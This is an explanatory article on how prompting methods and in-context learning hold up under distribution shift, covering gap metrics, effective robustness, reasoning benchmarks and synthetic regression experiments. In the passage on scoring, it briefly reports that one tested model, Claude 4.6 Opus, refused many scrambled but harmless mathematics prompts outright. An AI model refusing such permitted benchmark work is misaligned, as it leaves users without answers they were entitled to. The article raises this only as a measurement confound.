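# How in-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting hold up under distribution shift

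## Prompting methods, distribution shift and how the accuracy gap is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine which token comes next. Most users never change the weights. They put the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues, either as a bare question or as a question preceded by a few solved examples, called demonstrations. In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

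Two refinements date from 2022. A demonstration can include a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning written out before the answer. A user can also sample several chains of thought for the same question and keep the most frequent final answer, a method known as self-consistency or majority voting. Reasoning models now write a long chain of thought before answering without any demonstration, because developers train them to do so, usually by reinforcement learning.

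Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from, in training or in the prompt, and the data it is tested on. Accuracy usually falls under distribution shift, and the size of the fall matters to anyone relying on a prompt that worked on earlier inputs. It also bears on a dispute about what demonstrations do. They may only help the model identify a task it already knows from training (task recognition), or the model may infer a new input-output rule from them (task learning). Shifted test items can help decide between these accounts, provided we know how they differ from the training data and from the demonstrations.

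### One task under four prompts

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a toy task that makes the methods easy to compare. The model must join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". Suppose the test item is "Ada Maria Byron King", whose correct answer is "aang".

| Method | What stands before the test question | What comes back |
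|---|---|---|
| Question only (zero-shot) | Nothing | An answer |
| Demonstrations (few-shot) | "Lady Gaga" with the answer "ya", and a few more solved names | An answer in the same form |
| Demonstrations with chains of thought | The same names, each with its steps: "Lady" ends in "y", "Gaga" ends in "a", so the answer is "ya" | Four letters found one after another, then the answer |
| Self-consistency | The same prompt as in the row above | Many sampled chains, and the answer that most of them reach |

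The top two rows follow a distinction from *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which compared over 350 question-answering models. Zero-shot inference gives the model only the test item, while in-context learning adds one or more solved items from a training set.

The effect of written steps is easier to see in arithmetic. In Wei and colleagues' opening example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the demonstration in the prompt contained only a question and its answer, the model answered 27. When the same demonstration also included the reasoning, the model worked through the subtraction and addition and answered 9. Two controls help narrow down the cause. In one, the demonstrations led the model to print a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra tokens to compute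 with but no written steps. In the other, the reasoning came after the answer. Both did about as well as plain demonstrations, so the gain seems to depend on writing real steps before the answer. This is some evidence that the worked examples do more than activate relevant knowledge. However, the model could equally well have learned step-by-step arithmetic in training and needed only a cue to use it, so the result does not show that it learned the procedure from the prompt.

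In 2022 the gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (weights). Training for reasoning has since removed that threshold. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) note in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, ranked among the top three in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems on olympiad-level problems.

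Self-consistency changes how the user reads out the answer and leaves the prompt alone. Ordinarily a model can decode greedily, taking the likeliest token at every step, which gives one chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead drew tokens at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities, so that repeated runs gave different chains, and took 40 of them per question. If the m sampled chains end in the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns

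â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), with i running from 1 to m,

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if chain i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise. Suppose five chains for the four-word name end in "aang", "aang", "ang", "aang" and "aag". The vote returns "aang", with three of five, and discards the reasoning. The method needs answers that a program can match exactly, which suits letter strings and numbers better than essays. Whether voting narrows or widens an accuracy gap depends on whether the wrong answers scatter or agree.

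### Out of distribution for the prompt, or for the training data

A review of the field, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), describes every dataset as a probability distribution over inputs x and correct outputs y, and splits it into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes the task, the rule that relates outputs to inputs. The review compares such distributions across pretraining, any later training, and testing. With prompting, it helps to treat the demonstrations as having their own distribution, separate from those of the training data and the test items.

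The letter task shows why one must distinguish shift relative to the prompt from shift relative to the training data. Wang and colleagues put two-word names in the prompt, tested on four-word names, and called this setting out-of-distribution. It is out-of-distribution relative to the prompt, but the training text of a large model includes acronyms of every length, word puzzles, and programs that take the final character of each string in a list. A model that joins four letters correctly may have generalized from the two-word demonstrations, or it may have recognized a task that appeared many times in its training text, at all lengths. Conversely, if the demonstrations and test items both use an invented script that exists nowhere else, the test is in-distribution relative to the prompt but well outside the training data. A description of a test as "out-of-distribution" therefore needs to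 name the reference data.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so they often have to guess how it differs from the test data. The review uses the category "assumed shift" for experiments whose designers suppose such a difference without checking it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, criticize more recent robustness tests for the same assumption. They split real user prompts from a public collection by date, user group and place into 192 pairs of training and evaluation sets, then measured how much the sets in each pair differed. One of their measures, MAUVE, converts two bodies of text to vectors and compares them; scores near 0 mean little overlap. Scores averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different places, so the shift was much larger between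 places, although both splits would count as "shifted".

In their headline result, models fine-tuned (trained further) on one set of users lost on average 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models fine-tuned on the target users' own prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. This loss rate does not measure the accuracy gap, because a model whose answers are all slightly worse can lose every comparison. The shift they measured was between fine-tuning prompts and later prompts, so the result does not establish what text the base models had already been trained on.

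### Kinds of shift

In an *input shift*, which statisticians call covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the demonstrations might use names of singers and the test items names of chemical compounds, while the task is still to join the last letters. Most tests in this literature use input shifts, because the same rule gives the right answer and a failure is easy to interpret.

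A *rule shift* changes p(y | x). For example, the names stay the same, but the model must now join their first letters. This is close to unfair for an ordinary classifier, because the same input has one correct output in training and another in the test. The 2022 review points out that prompting can avoid this problem, because an instruction in the input can specify which rule applies. Demonstrations can also show the rule. If their labels contradict the rule from training, a model that only recognizes the familiar task will answer wrongly, while a model that learns from the prompt can follow the new rule. Rule shift is therefore the most direct way to separate task recognition from task learning.

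*Length shift* is an input shift in the number of steps a problem takes. *Length generalization* is success on problems that need more steps than any in training or in the prompt. Experimenters can test for it by splitting existing data into short and long items, or by generating items of any length.

A *format shift* changes the layout or wording but keeps the content. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the symbols of each word, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, or interleaving it with a second problem. Each time, they told the model how to undo the change. The mathematics stays the same, but the model must decode the text before solving the problem, so a drop in accuracy can come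 from either stage. Golikov and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with several unaltered problems in a row, which required no decoding.

*Adversarial selection* picks or builds test items on which a shortcut fails. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right answer on ordinary items but not on shifted ones. An experimenter who knows the shortcut can write items against it. One who doesn't can run a particular model and keep the items it gets wrong, but those items may be hard mainly for models of that generation. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of Swag, a commonsense test that its makers had filtered in this way. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

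### Four ways to state a loss of accuracy

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, in percentage points:

gap = acc(ID) − acc(OOD),

where ID stands for test items from the same source as the reference data and OOD for items from a different source. The relative drop divides the gap by the starting level:

relative drop = (acc(ID) − acc(OOD)) / acc(ID).

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% and a fall from 40% to 20% are both gaps of 20 percentage points, but the relative drops are 22% and 50%. Researchers often write "a drop of 20%" in published abstracts without specifying whether the drop is absolute or relative.

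When the shifted items are perturbed copies, test items altered in a controlled way, each copy has an original to stand beside, and one can subtract item by item. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model solves original i and 0 if it does not, and let c′ᵢ be the same for the copy. Then over n pairs

paired drop = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − c′ᵢ).

With one copy per original, the paired drop equals the ordinary accuracy gap but has a smaller standard error (the typical size of the chance error). Problems that the model solves in both forms, or in neither, contribute zero, so differences in difficulty between problems mostly cancel. For example, a model might solve 80 of 100 original problems. On the copies, it fails 14 of those 80 and solves 4 of the 20 it had missed, for a score of 70. The paired drop is 10 points, with a standard error of about 4.1 points. Two unrelated sets of 100 problems with the same scores would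 give the same 10-point gap with a standard error of about 6.1 points.

None of these measures takes account of how good the model was to begin with, except in the crude form of a division. Taori and colleagues put the difficulty with two imaginary image classifiers, one that falls from 80% to 75% and one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is ahead on the shifted set, but only because it is a better classifier all round, and it lost nearly three times as much. Their proposal was to ask how a model compares with others of the same in-distribution accuracy. One plots many ordinary models, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, and fits a baseline β through them. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that baseline:

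ρ(f) = acc(OOD) − β(acc(ID)).

Suppose the fitted line is OOD = 0.9 × ID − 10, in percent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80 | 90 |
| OOD accuracy | 66 | 70 |
| Accuracy gap | 14 points | 20 points |
| Relative drop | 17.5% | 22.2% |
| OOD accuracy expected from the line | 62 | 71 |
| Effective robustness | +4 points | −1 point |

Someone who needs the most right answers on the shifted items should still choose Model B. Model A is more interesting to study because it keeps more of its accuracy than its peers do. A model exactly on the line has a gap of 18 points at 80% and 19 points at 90%, so B's higher accuracy before the shift accounts for one of the six points separating the two models' gaps, and the difference in effective robustness accounts for the other five.

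Higher effective robustness alone doesn't show that a change to a model is useful, because the change can also lower both in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness (unrelated to the relative drop), which is the changed model's OOD accuracy minus the original model's. A useful change should improve both effective and relative robustness.

The straight line in the example is a simplification. Accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100, yet this line would give a negative OOD accuracy to any model below about 11%. In practice researchers stretch both axes before they fit. Taori and colleagues, and later Awadalla and colleagues for language models, used the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), with x as a fraction. The baseline then becomes

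β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit undoes the logit and w and b are the fitted slope and intercept. On this scale the step from 80% to 90% is as long as the step from 50% to 69%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, preferred the closely related probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The choice between the two hardly matters. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared fits for a standard set of small images, CIFAR-10, and found that the line explained 98.1% of the variance on raw axes, 99.6% on probit axes and 99.8% on logit axes. Effective robustness itself still comes out in percentage points, because the baseline converts back before the subtraction.

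Calculating ρ this way assumes that models' ID and OOD accuracies fall along a line. Miller and colleagues found very tight linear trends across many image tasks, but none in some others. For example, models with 95% ID accuracy on slides of breast tissue scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a hospital that was absent from training. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the trend stays curved even on probit axes when the data contain spurious correlations, which are features that go along with the right answer without being the reason for it. The best-known tests of reasoning shortcuts in language models contain such correlations. If the trend is curved, a value of ρ from a straight-line fit partly reflects the poor fit.

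A second weakness concerns the reference set. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on ImageNet, a labelled photo collection, with models trained on captioned pictures from another collection, YFCC. With ImageNet as the in-distribution test, the YFCC models looked more robust. With a YFCC test set in its place, the ImageNet models did. Each group gained from being measured against data it had not trained on, because its reference score was lower and the line then demanded less of it. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both reference scores at once:

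β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

In a related comparison of models trained on ImageNet with models trained on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one shifted test set shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6. Prompted and fine-tuned language models also have different training sets, so a single reference test can favour the prompted model in the same way.

### What can distort a gap

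The most common problem is too few items. If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy on 100 items, that is 4 points. The gap between two separate sets of that size and accuracy has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so an observed gap of 10 points is compatible with no true gap. The problem is worse in competition mathematics. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, which gives a standard error of 7.3 points at 80% accuracy. Golikov and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 8 or 16 times. Repeated attempts give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on those problems, but they do not increase the number of problems.

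Leaked test items are harder to detect. If the training data included the original problems but not the altered copies, part of the gap comes from memorization, and the model may be no worse at the altered problems than at other new ones. If the altered problems leaked too, the gap can disappear because the model memorized both versions. Štefánik and colleagues address this by obtaining unpublished problems. Their contest uses 180 problems, half of which had never been on the internet, and keeps the 30 test problems private.

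If a model solves two test sets almost completely, it shows no accuracy gap between them, even if it would have shown one on harder sets. A model that scores 52% on two-way questions can lose only two points before it reaches chance. When test items are selected adversarially, the gap also depends a good deal on how a model compares with the one used to select them. Taori and colleagues looked at ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 classifier had got wrong. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored near the chance level of 0.5%. Among strong models above it, each further point on ordinary ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

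The shifted items may also simply be harder. Golikov and colleagues raise this objection to two popular ways of altering mathematics problems. If the experimenter changes the numbers, a wrong answer may come from a slip in arithmetic rather than faulty reasoning. If the experimenter adds conditions, the model may fail because it cannot handle any problem of that size. For natural datasets, human accuracy provides a partial check. Taori and colleagues relied on the finding that people score about equally well on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of its test set, so mislabelled or unreadable pictures do not explain the models' drop in accuracy.

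Word problems with identical logic can still differ in difficulty. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used templates in which the names and numbers of a word problem are blanks. These are usually filled at random, but Mondorf and colleagues searched for the fillings most likely to make a given model fail. Their best predictor of difficulty was the distance between the model's internal activations while it wrote an answer and its activations on variants it had solved correctly. For one Llama model, a wrongly answered variant had the larger distance in 74% to 80% of comparisons with a correctly answered one, depending on the dataset. The search changed one blank at a time and kept the candidates with the greatest distance. With five worked demonstrations in every prompt, it produced accuracy drops up to five times as large as random filling did. The models were from the 2024 Llama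 3 and Qwen 2.5 generation, so the absolute figures are dated, but the ratio is still relevant. Two teams can use the same templates and model and publish drops that differ fivefold because one estimated an average and the other searched for something near the worst case.

A scoring program counts anything other than the right answer as wrong. Golikov and colleagues counted outputs that reached the token limit (32,000 tokens in their perturbation tests) as failures, and one of the models they tested, Claude 4.6 Opus, refused many of the scrambled prompts outright. A refusal fails the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. The number of cut-off answers depends on the token limit the experimenter chose, and models tend to reason longer on altered problems, so a tight limit widens the accuracy gap. Dropping the unfinished answers would not fix this, because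 they are more likely to come from hard problems. It is better to report refusals, cut-offs and wrong answers separately.

### A threshold for calling an answer robust

All the measures so far describe a model's average over many problems. A rule from 2026 goes down to the single problem. In the contest of Štefánik and colleagues, entrants receive a model and a problem that it solves, and must predict whether the solution is robust, meaning that the model still succeeds when the problem changes in specified ways, or spurious. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, who entered the contest, set out the labelling rule and checked it against all 82 published labels. Let a₀ be the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the original problem, and let a(φ) be its accuracy on rewrites of type φ, such as rephrasing, renaming, typing errors or a distracting clause.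 The largest drop is

Δ = max over φ of (a₀ − a(φ)).

The rule covers only problems with a₀ = 1. An answer counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. Answers in between get no label. For example, a model that always solves the original problem, 95% of the rephrased versions and 60% of the versions with a distracting clause has Δ = 0.40, so its answer is spurious.

Taking the maximum makes the rule strict and sensitive to chance. If a model solves 95% of rewrites of every type and makes ten attempts at each of seven types, the rule would label it "robust" only about 53% of the time. In about 8% of cases, bad luck in a single type would lead to the label "spurious", and in the rest the model would get no label.

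The more serious doubt is about what the label means. Six of the seven types of rewrite leave the answer unchanged. The seventh inserts a premise that conflicts with the others. This makes the problem unsolvable, and the model is supposed to point that out. Ishraq and colleagues found that this type was decisive in 43% of cases in the organizers' olympiad sample, while surface changes such as rewording decided 10% or fewer. Those percentages come from only seven problems. If they hold up, "spurious" in this contest often means that the model failed to check a premise, which is a different fault from reaching the original answer by a shortcut. Ishraq and colleagues also compared different models' labels on the same problem, and among four small open models the labels agreed in all 20 pairs. This suggests that the labels assigned so far depend more on the problem than on the model.

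## Linear regression from examples, where the shift is known exactly

Researchers who train a small model from scratch on generated numbers choose both the training and test distributions, so they know exactly how the two differ and can change one property at a time. Much later work follows the version of this experiment that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues designed in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022).

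Garg and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 9.5 million parameters (the network's own weights, not the weights in the regression problem). Its training data contained no text. Each prompt was a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … followed by a new input. Every x was a vector of 20 numbers, and every y was the weighted sum w · x. The weight vector w stayed the same within a prompt but did not appear in it. For each prompt, the researchers drew a new w and new inputs from a standard normal distribution. In this setting, a task is a vector w, and the pairs are its demonstrations.

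Training adjusted the parameters θ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

minimize over θ: E[ (1/(k+1)) Σᵢ (M_θ(Pⁱ) − w · xᵢ₊₁)² ], with i running from 0 to k,

where Pⁱ consists of the first i pairs and the next input. The model therefore practised predicting after no demonstrations, after one, after two, and so on. At test time the parameters were frozen, so anything the model picked up about a new w had to come from the prompt.

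The natural comparison is ordinary least squares, which picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors on the pairs (and the shortest one if several tie). Because the answers are numbers, performance is measured by squared error rather than accuracy. On the scale that Garg and colleagues use, always answering zero scores 1 and a perfect predictor scores 0. Least squares reaches 0 after 20 demonstrations. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40.

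Memorization cannot explain this result. Training included 32 million weight vectors, and using the best of them for each test prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained the model on only 10,000 distinct vectors, the best of those would have left an error of 0.5, yet the model did nearly as well as before. The model was computing new weight vectors from the demonstrations, which is task learning, though only within the one family of rules it was trained on.

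### How training expectations pull an answer

For example, suppose the prompt pairs the input (1, 0) with the output 3 and (0, 1) with −1. Least squares then gives w = (3, −1) and predicts 2 · 3 + 1 · (−1) = 5 for the input (2, 1).

Now suppose the labels contain noise with variance 1, and that the weights in past tasks followed a standard normal distribution. A weight of 3 is then rare, and part of the observed 3 is probably noise. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, give the predictor with the lowest expected error for training data of this kind, which is ridge regression:

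ŷ = x · (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the demonstration inputs, y holds their labels and σ² is the noise variance. In the example XᵀX is the identity matrix I, so the formula halves both weights to (1.5, −0.5) and predicts 2.5.

Whether this halving helps depends on the task. If tasks come from the standard normal distribution, as in training, ridge regression has an expected squared error of 2.5 at the input (2, 1), against 5 for least squares. But if the true weights are (3, −1), which are unusual under that distribution, ridge regression's error averages 7.5 over repeated draws of the noise, while least squares stays at 5. With more demonstrations, ridge regression shrinks its prediction less. Given n noisy copies of each pair whose labels average 3 and −1, it predicts 5n/(n + 1), which is 4 for n = 4 and 4.5 for n = 9.

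Garg and colleagues trained without noise, and as σ² goes to zero the formula becomes least squares. It then pulls the weights toward zero only in directions that the demonstrations don't determine. Given only the first pair, both methods set the unknown second weight to zero and predict 6.

### Which shifts the trained model tolerates

Garg and colleagues then changed the test prompts but not the trained model. Least squares would have zero error in every row of this table.

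| Change at test time | Transformer's error after 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Weight vector multiplied by ⅓, ½, 2, 3 | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016, 0.0278 |
| Inputs multiplied by ⅓, ½, 2, 3 | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043, 0.58 |
| All inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| Demonstration inputs share one pattern of plus and minus signs, the test input usually has another | 0.004 |

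Tripling the weight vector, which makes the task unusual in the same way as the worked example, increased the error about 46-fold, though it stayed small. Tripling the inputs increased the error nearly a thousandfold. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the model matched least squares for the first ten demonstrations and then stopped improving. With noisy labels, it followed least squares, including the spike in error when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Ridge regression would have been better there, but the training data had no noise, so training did not reward it.

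New weight vectors thus did much less harm than new inputs. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out why for a much simpler network, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. If the training inputs have covariance Λ (a matrix recording how widely they spread in each direction) and the training prompts are long, the trained layer predicts

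ŷ ≈ x · Λ⁻¹ · ( (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ )

from M demonstrations. With many demonstrations, the bracket comes close to Λ′w, where Λ′ is the covariance of the inputs in the test prompt. If Λ′ = Λ, the two matrices cancel and the answer is right for any w and any test input. If someone doubles all the demonstration inputs, Λ′ = 4Λ and the answer is four times too large, and further demonstrations do not help. Least squares avoids the mistake because it computes the covariance from the prompt, whereas the trained layer has the old one fixed in its parameters.

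This layer stayed brittle even after training on prompts with many different covariances. Larger, nonlinear transformers were less brittle, especially after this kind of training. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports an improvement from drawing a new variance between 0 and 2 for each input coordinate in every training prompt.

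Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested whether any of this robustness is special to transformers. They compared transformers with set-based networks, which process each demonstration separately, average the results and combine the average with the new input. The order of the demonstrations therefore doesn't affect the output, which suits regression, where order is irrelevant. They trained both kinds of network on ten-dimensional inputs centred on 0, then moved the centre of every coordinate to 2 (a "mild" shift) or 4 (a "severe" shift). The transformers performed better without a shift and degraded more gradually under the mild shift, while the set-based networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither could learn from its demonstrations.

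Even the "mild" shift is large. Moving the centre to 2 raises the expected squared length of an input from 10 to 50, and moving it to 4 raises it to 170. By comparison, tripling the inputs, the most extreme case in the earlier experiment, multiplies it by nine. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz chose such remote prompts because two models that both minimize the training loss perfectly must agree on prompts that are likely in training, and can differ only on prompts far from the training distribution. For both architectures, the ranking without a shift did not predict the ranking under a shift, so the fitted baseline that effective robustness requires would be of little use here.

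### In-context learning as inference over known tasks

The worked example treats prediction as Bayesian inference. The predictor starts with a distribution over tasks (the prior), updates it on the demonstrations, and averages its predictions over the updated distribution. One prominent account of in-context learning holds that language models do this with the tasks in their training text. This account formalizes task recognition and predicts failure on any task with no counterpart in training.

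Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this by limiting training to a fixed list of weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾. The optimal predictor for such training uses the average

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² ),

which gives most weight to the listed vectors that fit the demonstrations best. Suppose the list held only (2, 0) and (1, 1), and take the two pairs from the worked example. The squared errors sum to 2 for the first vector and 8 for the second, so the first gets about 95% of the weight and the prediction at (2, 1) is about 3.95. Repeating the demonstrations moves it towards 4. It can never reach 5, because no mixture of the two listed vectors gives 5.

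Raventós and colleagues used eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 demonstrations per prompt, and lists of training tasks of different lengths. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like this list-bound predictor, performing excellently on listed tasks and poorly on new ones. With longer lists it moved towards ridge regression, which can handle any weight vector. The switch was sharpest between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks. Extra training data for the same tasks moved the model closer to the list-bound predictor below that range and closer to ridge regression above it. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider ones raised it.

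Above the threshold, the transformer also did slightly worse on its training tasks than a predictor limited to the list of those tasks would have. It could handle new tasks because it did not fully minimize the training loss. This is evidence against the strict Bayesian account, in which the prior is the list of training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a normal prior over all weight vectors, so the results are still consistent with a looser account in which the model behaves as if its prior were broader than its training data. The looser account is harder to test because someone must first specify how much broader the prior is.

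### How much of the task space training must cover

In that experiment, the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the listed ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Their weight vectors had ten dimensions and length 1, so they lay on the surface of a sphere. They trained models on a cap of that surface, which contained every vector within an angle φ of a fixed centre, and tested them on the rest. They trained 12 models, with φ ranging from 15° to 180°.

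When the training cap extended up to about 120° from its centre, the models did well on vectors inside the cap and worse on those outside it. With wider caps, they did equally well everywhere, including on vectors almost opposite the centre. With noisy labels, this transition happened at about 135°. A predictor that could use only vectors from the cap could not do equally well everywhere. For a 120° cap and a test vector 175° from the centre, the nearest training vector is 55° away, and using it would give an expected squared error of about 0.85, whereas the trained models had errors close to zero.

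A 120° cap covers 75% of the surface of an ordinary sphere but about 94% in ten dimensions, so the model had trained on nearly all possible tasks before it generalized fully to the rest. The threshold stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions, so the share of the surface covered evidently doesn't determine it. Partial generalization began with a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface in ten dimensions.

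They then trained 480 more models, varying the number of distinct tasks as well as the width of the cap. Models trained on few tasks memorized them, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks only inside that cap. Generalizing over the whole sphere required both a wide cap and many tasks, though a wider cap could partly make up for fewer tasks.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, reached a less favourable result when they trained a transformer on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space and tested it on inputs from the other ten dimensions. This shift does not affect least squares, but the transformer's error rose steeply. Their setup is the reverse of the subspace test in the table above, where the model had trained on all 20 dimensions. The transformer failed in much the same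 way when they limited the weight vectors to a subspace and left the inputs unrestricted.

Even a narrow cap contains vectors with components in every direction, but a subspace leaves some directions out, so training on it gives no signal about how to use them. If labels never depend on ten of the coordinates, the best predictor for that training ignores those ten. The result shows that the transformer has not learned least squares as a general procedure, though it may still approximate least squares closely wherever training required it.

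Even without any shift, Hill and colleagues found that least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer when there were more demonstrations than dimensions. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that transformers' squared error leveled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than simple gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps that reduce the error. For functions of the form ax + b, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) likewise reports that models match standard algorithms on familiar data without robustly learning the form of the function. It emphasizes the boundaries of the interval that contains nearly all training values.

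Coverage also matters when training mixes several families of functions. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on equal parts straight lines and sine waves. Given points from either family, it fitted the right kind of curve. Given points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it predicted reasonably well when one dominated but erratically when both contributed substantially. So the model could choose between the two families, as the Bayesian account predicts, but could not add functions from each.

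### What the 2026 theory adds

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, try to put a number on how much task shift a model can absorb. They let an adversary alter the distribution of test tasks by up to a distance ρ, roughly how far the weight vectors have to move on average. For a single linear attention layer, they bound the worst-case error by

ordinary error + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N,

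where d is the dimension of the inputs, N the number of demonstrations, and m the width of the vectors that the attention layer compares, their measure of capacity. The second term implies that the tolerable shift grows with √m, so a model needs four times the capacity to withstand twice the shift. They also conclude that the number of extra demonstrations needed grows with ρ². That does not follow from the bound alone, since keeping ρ²/√N constant would take N growing with ρ⁴, but their synthetic experiments fit the square law well.

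The bound rests on a lemma that the trained layer performs exact ridge regression on its prompt. This conflicts with the formula of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, in which the layer uses a covariance fixed in training, whereas ridge regression uses one computed from the prompt. The lemma also conflicts with *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024), which finds that a layer of this kind does best by taking one step of gradient descent. Zhang, Zhang and Liu checked their key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but that does not test whether the lemma describes the layer that training produces. Their bound covers only shifts in tasks, while shifted inputs caused most of the added error in the experiments above.

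*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) studies shifts in wording. It calls an instruction unsupported if training never paired it with the intended task. One example is "revert" in the Indian English sense of "reply", given to a model whose training data mostly used the word in code, where it means "undo". The argument can be illustrated as a running score, in log-odds, between the right task and a wrong one. Suppose the odd instruction gives the wrong task a lead of 6, and each demonstration gives the right task 1 point. After six demonstrations they are level, and after twelve the right task leads by about 400 to 1. The effect of a fixed instruction doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, so enough demonstrations outweigh it. But if every demonstration carries its own odd instruction, and each of those gives the wrong task 1.5 points, the wrong task gains 0.5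 points overall with every demonstration added.

The theorem assumes that an instruction's cost is finite even though the training data never paired it with the task, and this assumption cannot be confirmed from the training data alone. A separate error term covers the difference between the real model and the ideal Bayesian predictor.

A task with zero probability in training is harder, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Tong and colleagues conclude that the ideal predictor can reach such a task only through a plan that splits it into known steps, and that errors accumulate across those steps. The last-letter prompts with written-out steps are such a plan, because each step either takes a letter or joins two, and both operations are familiar. This argument applies to the ideal predictor, but the transformers studied by Raventós and colleagues and by Goddard and colleagues solved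 zero-probability tasks without a plan because they departed from that ideal.

*Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) found that when the rule itself shifted, more demonstrations in the context helped transformers if the shift was small but hurt them if it was severe.

### From regression to language models

Garg and colleagues left open how far their result applies to language models. They trained their transformer only on in-context regression, for 500,000 steps. A language model trains on text, only a small part of which is neat lists of solved examples, and whatever ability it has to learn from demonstrations is a by-product. An Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, criticises a related paper on these grounds. The paper's abstract led the post's writer to expect an explanation of few-shot learning in GPT, but the paper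 explained it only for regression problems.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a theoretical construction of a transformer that computes the exact least-squares answer for simple linear regression. This proves that the architecture can express the method, but it doesn't show that training on text, or even on regression prompts, would find those parameters.

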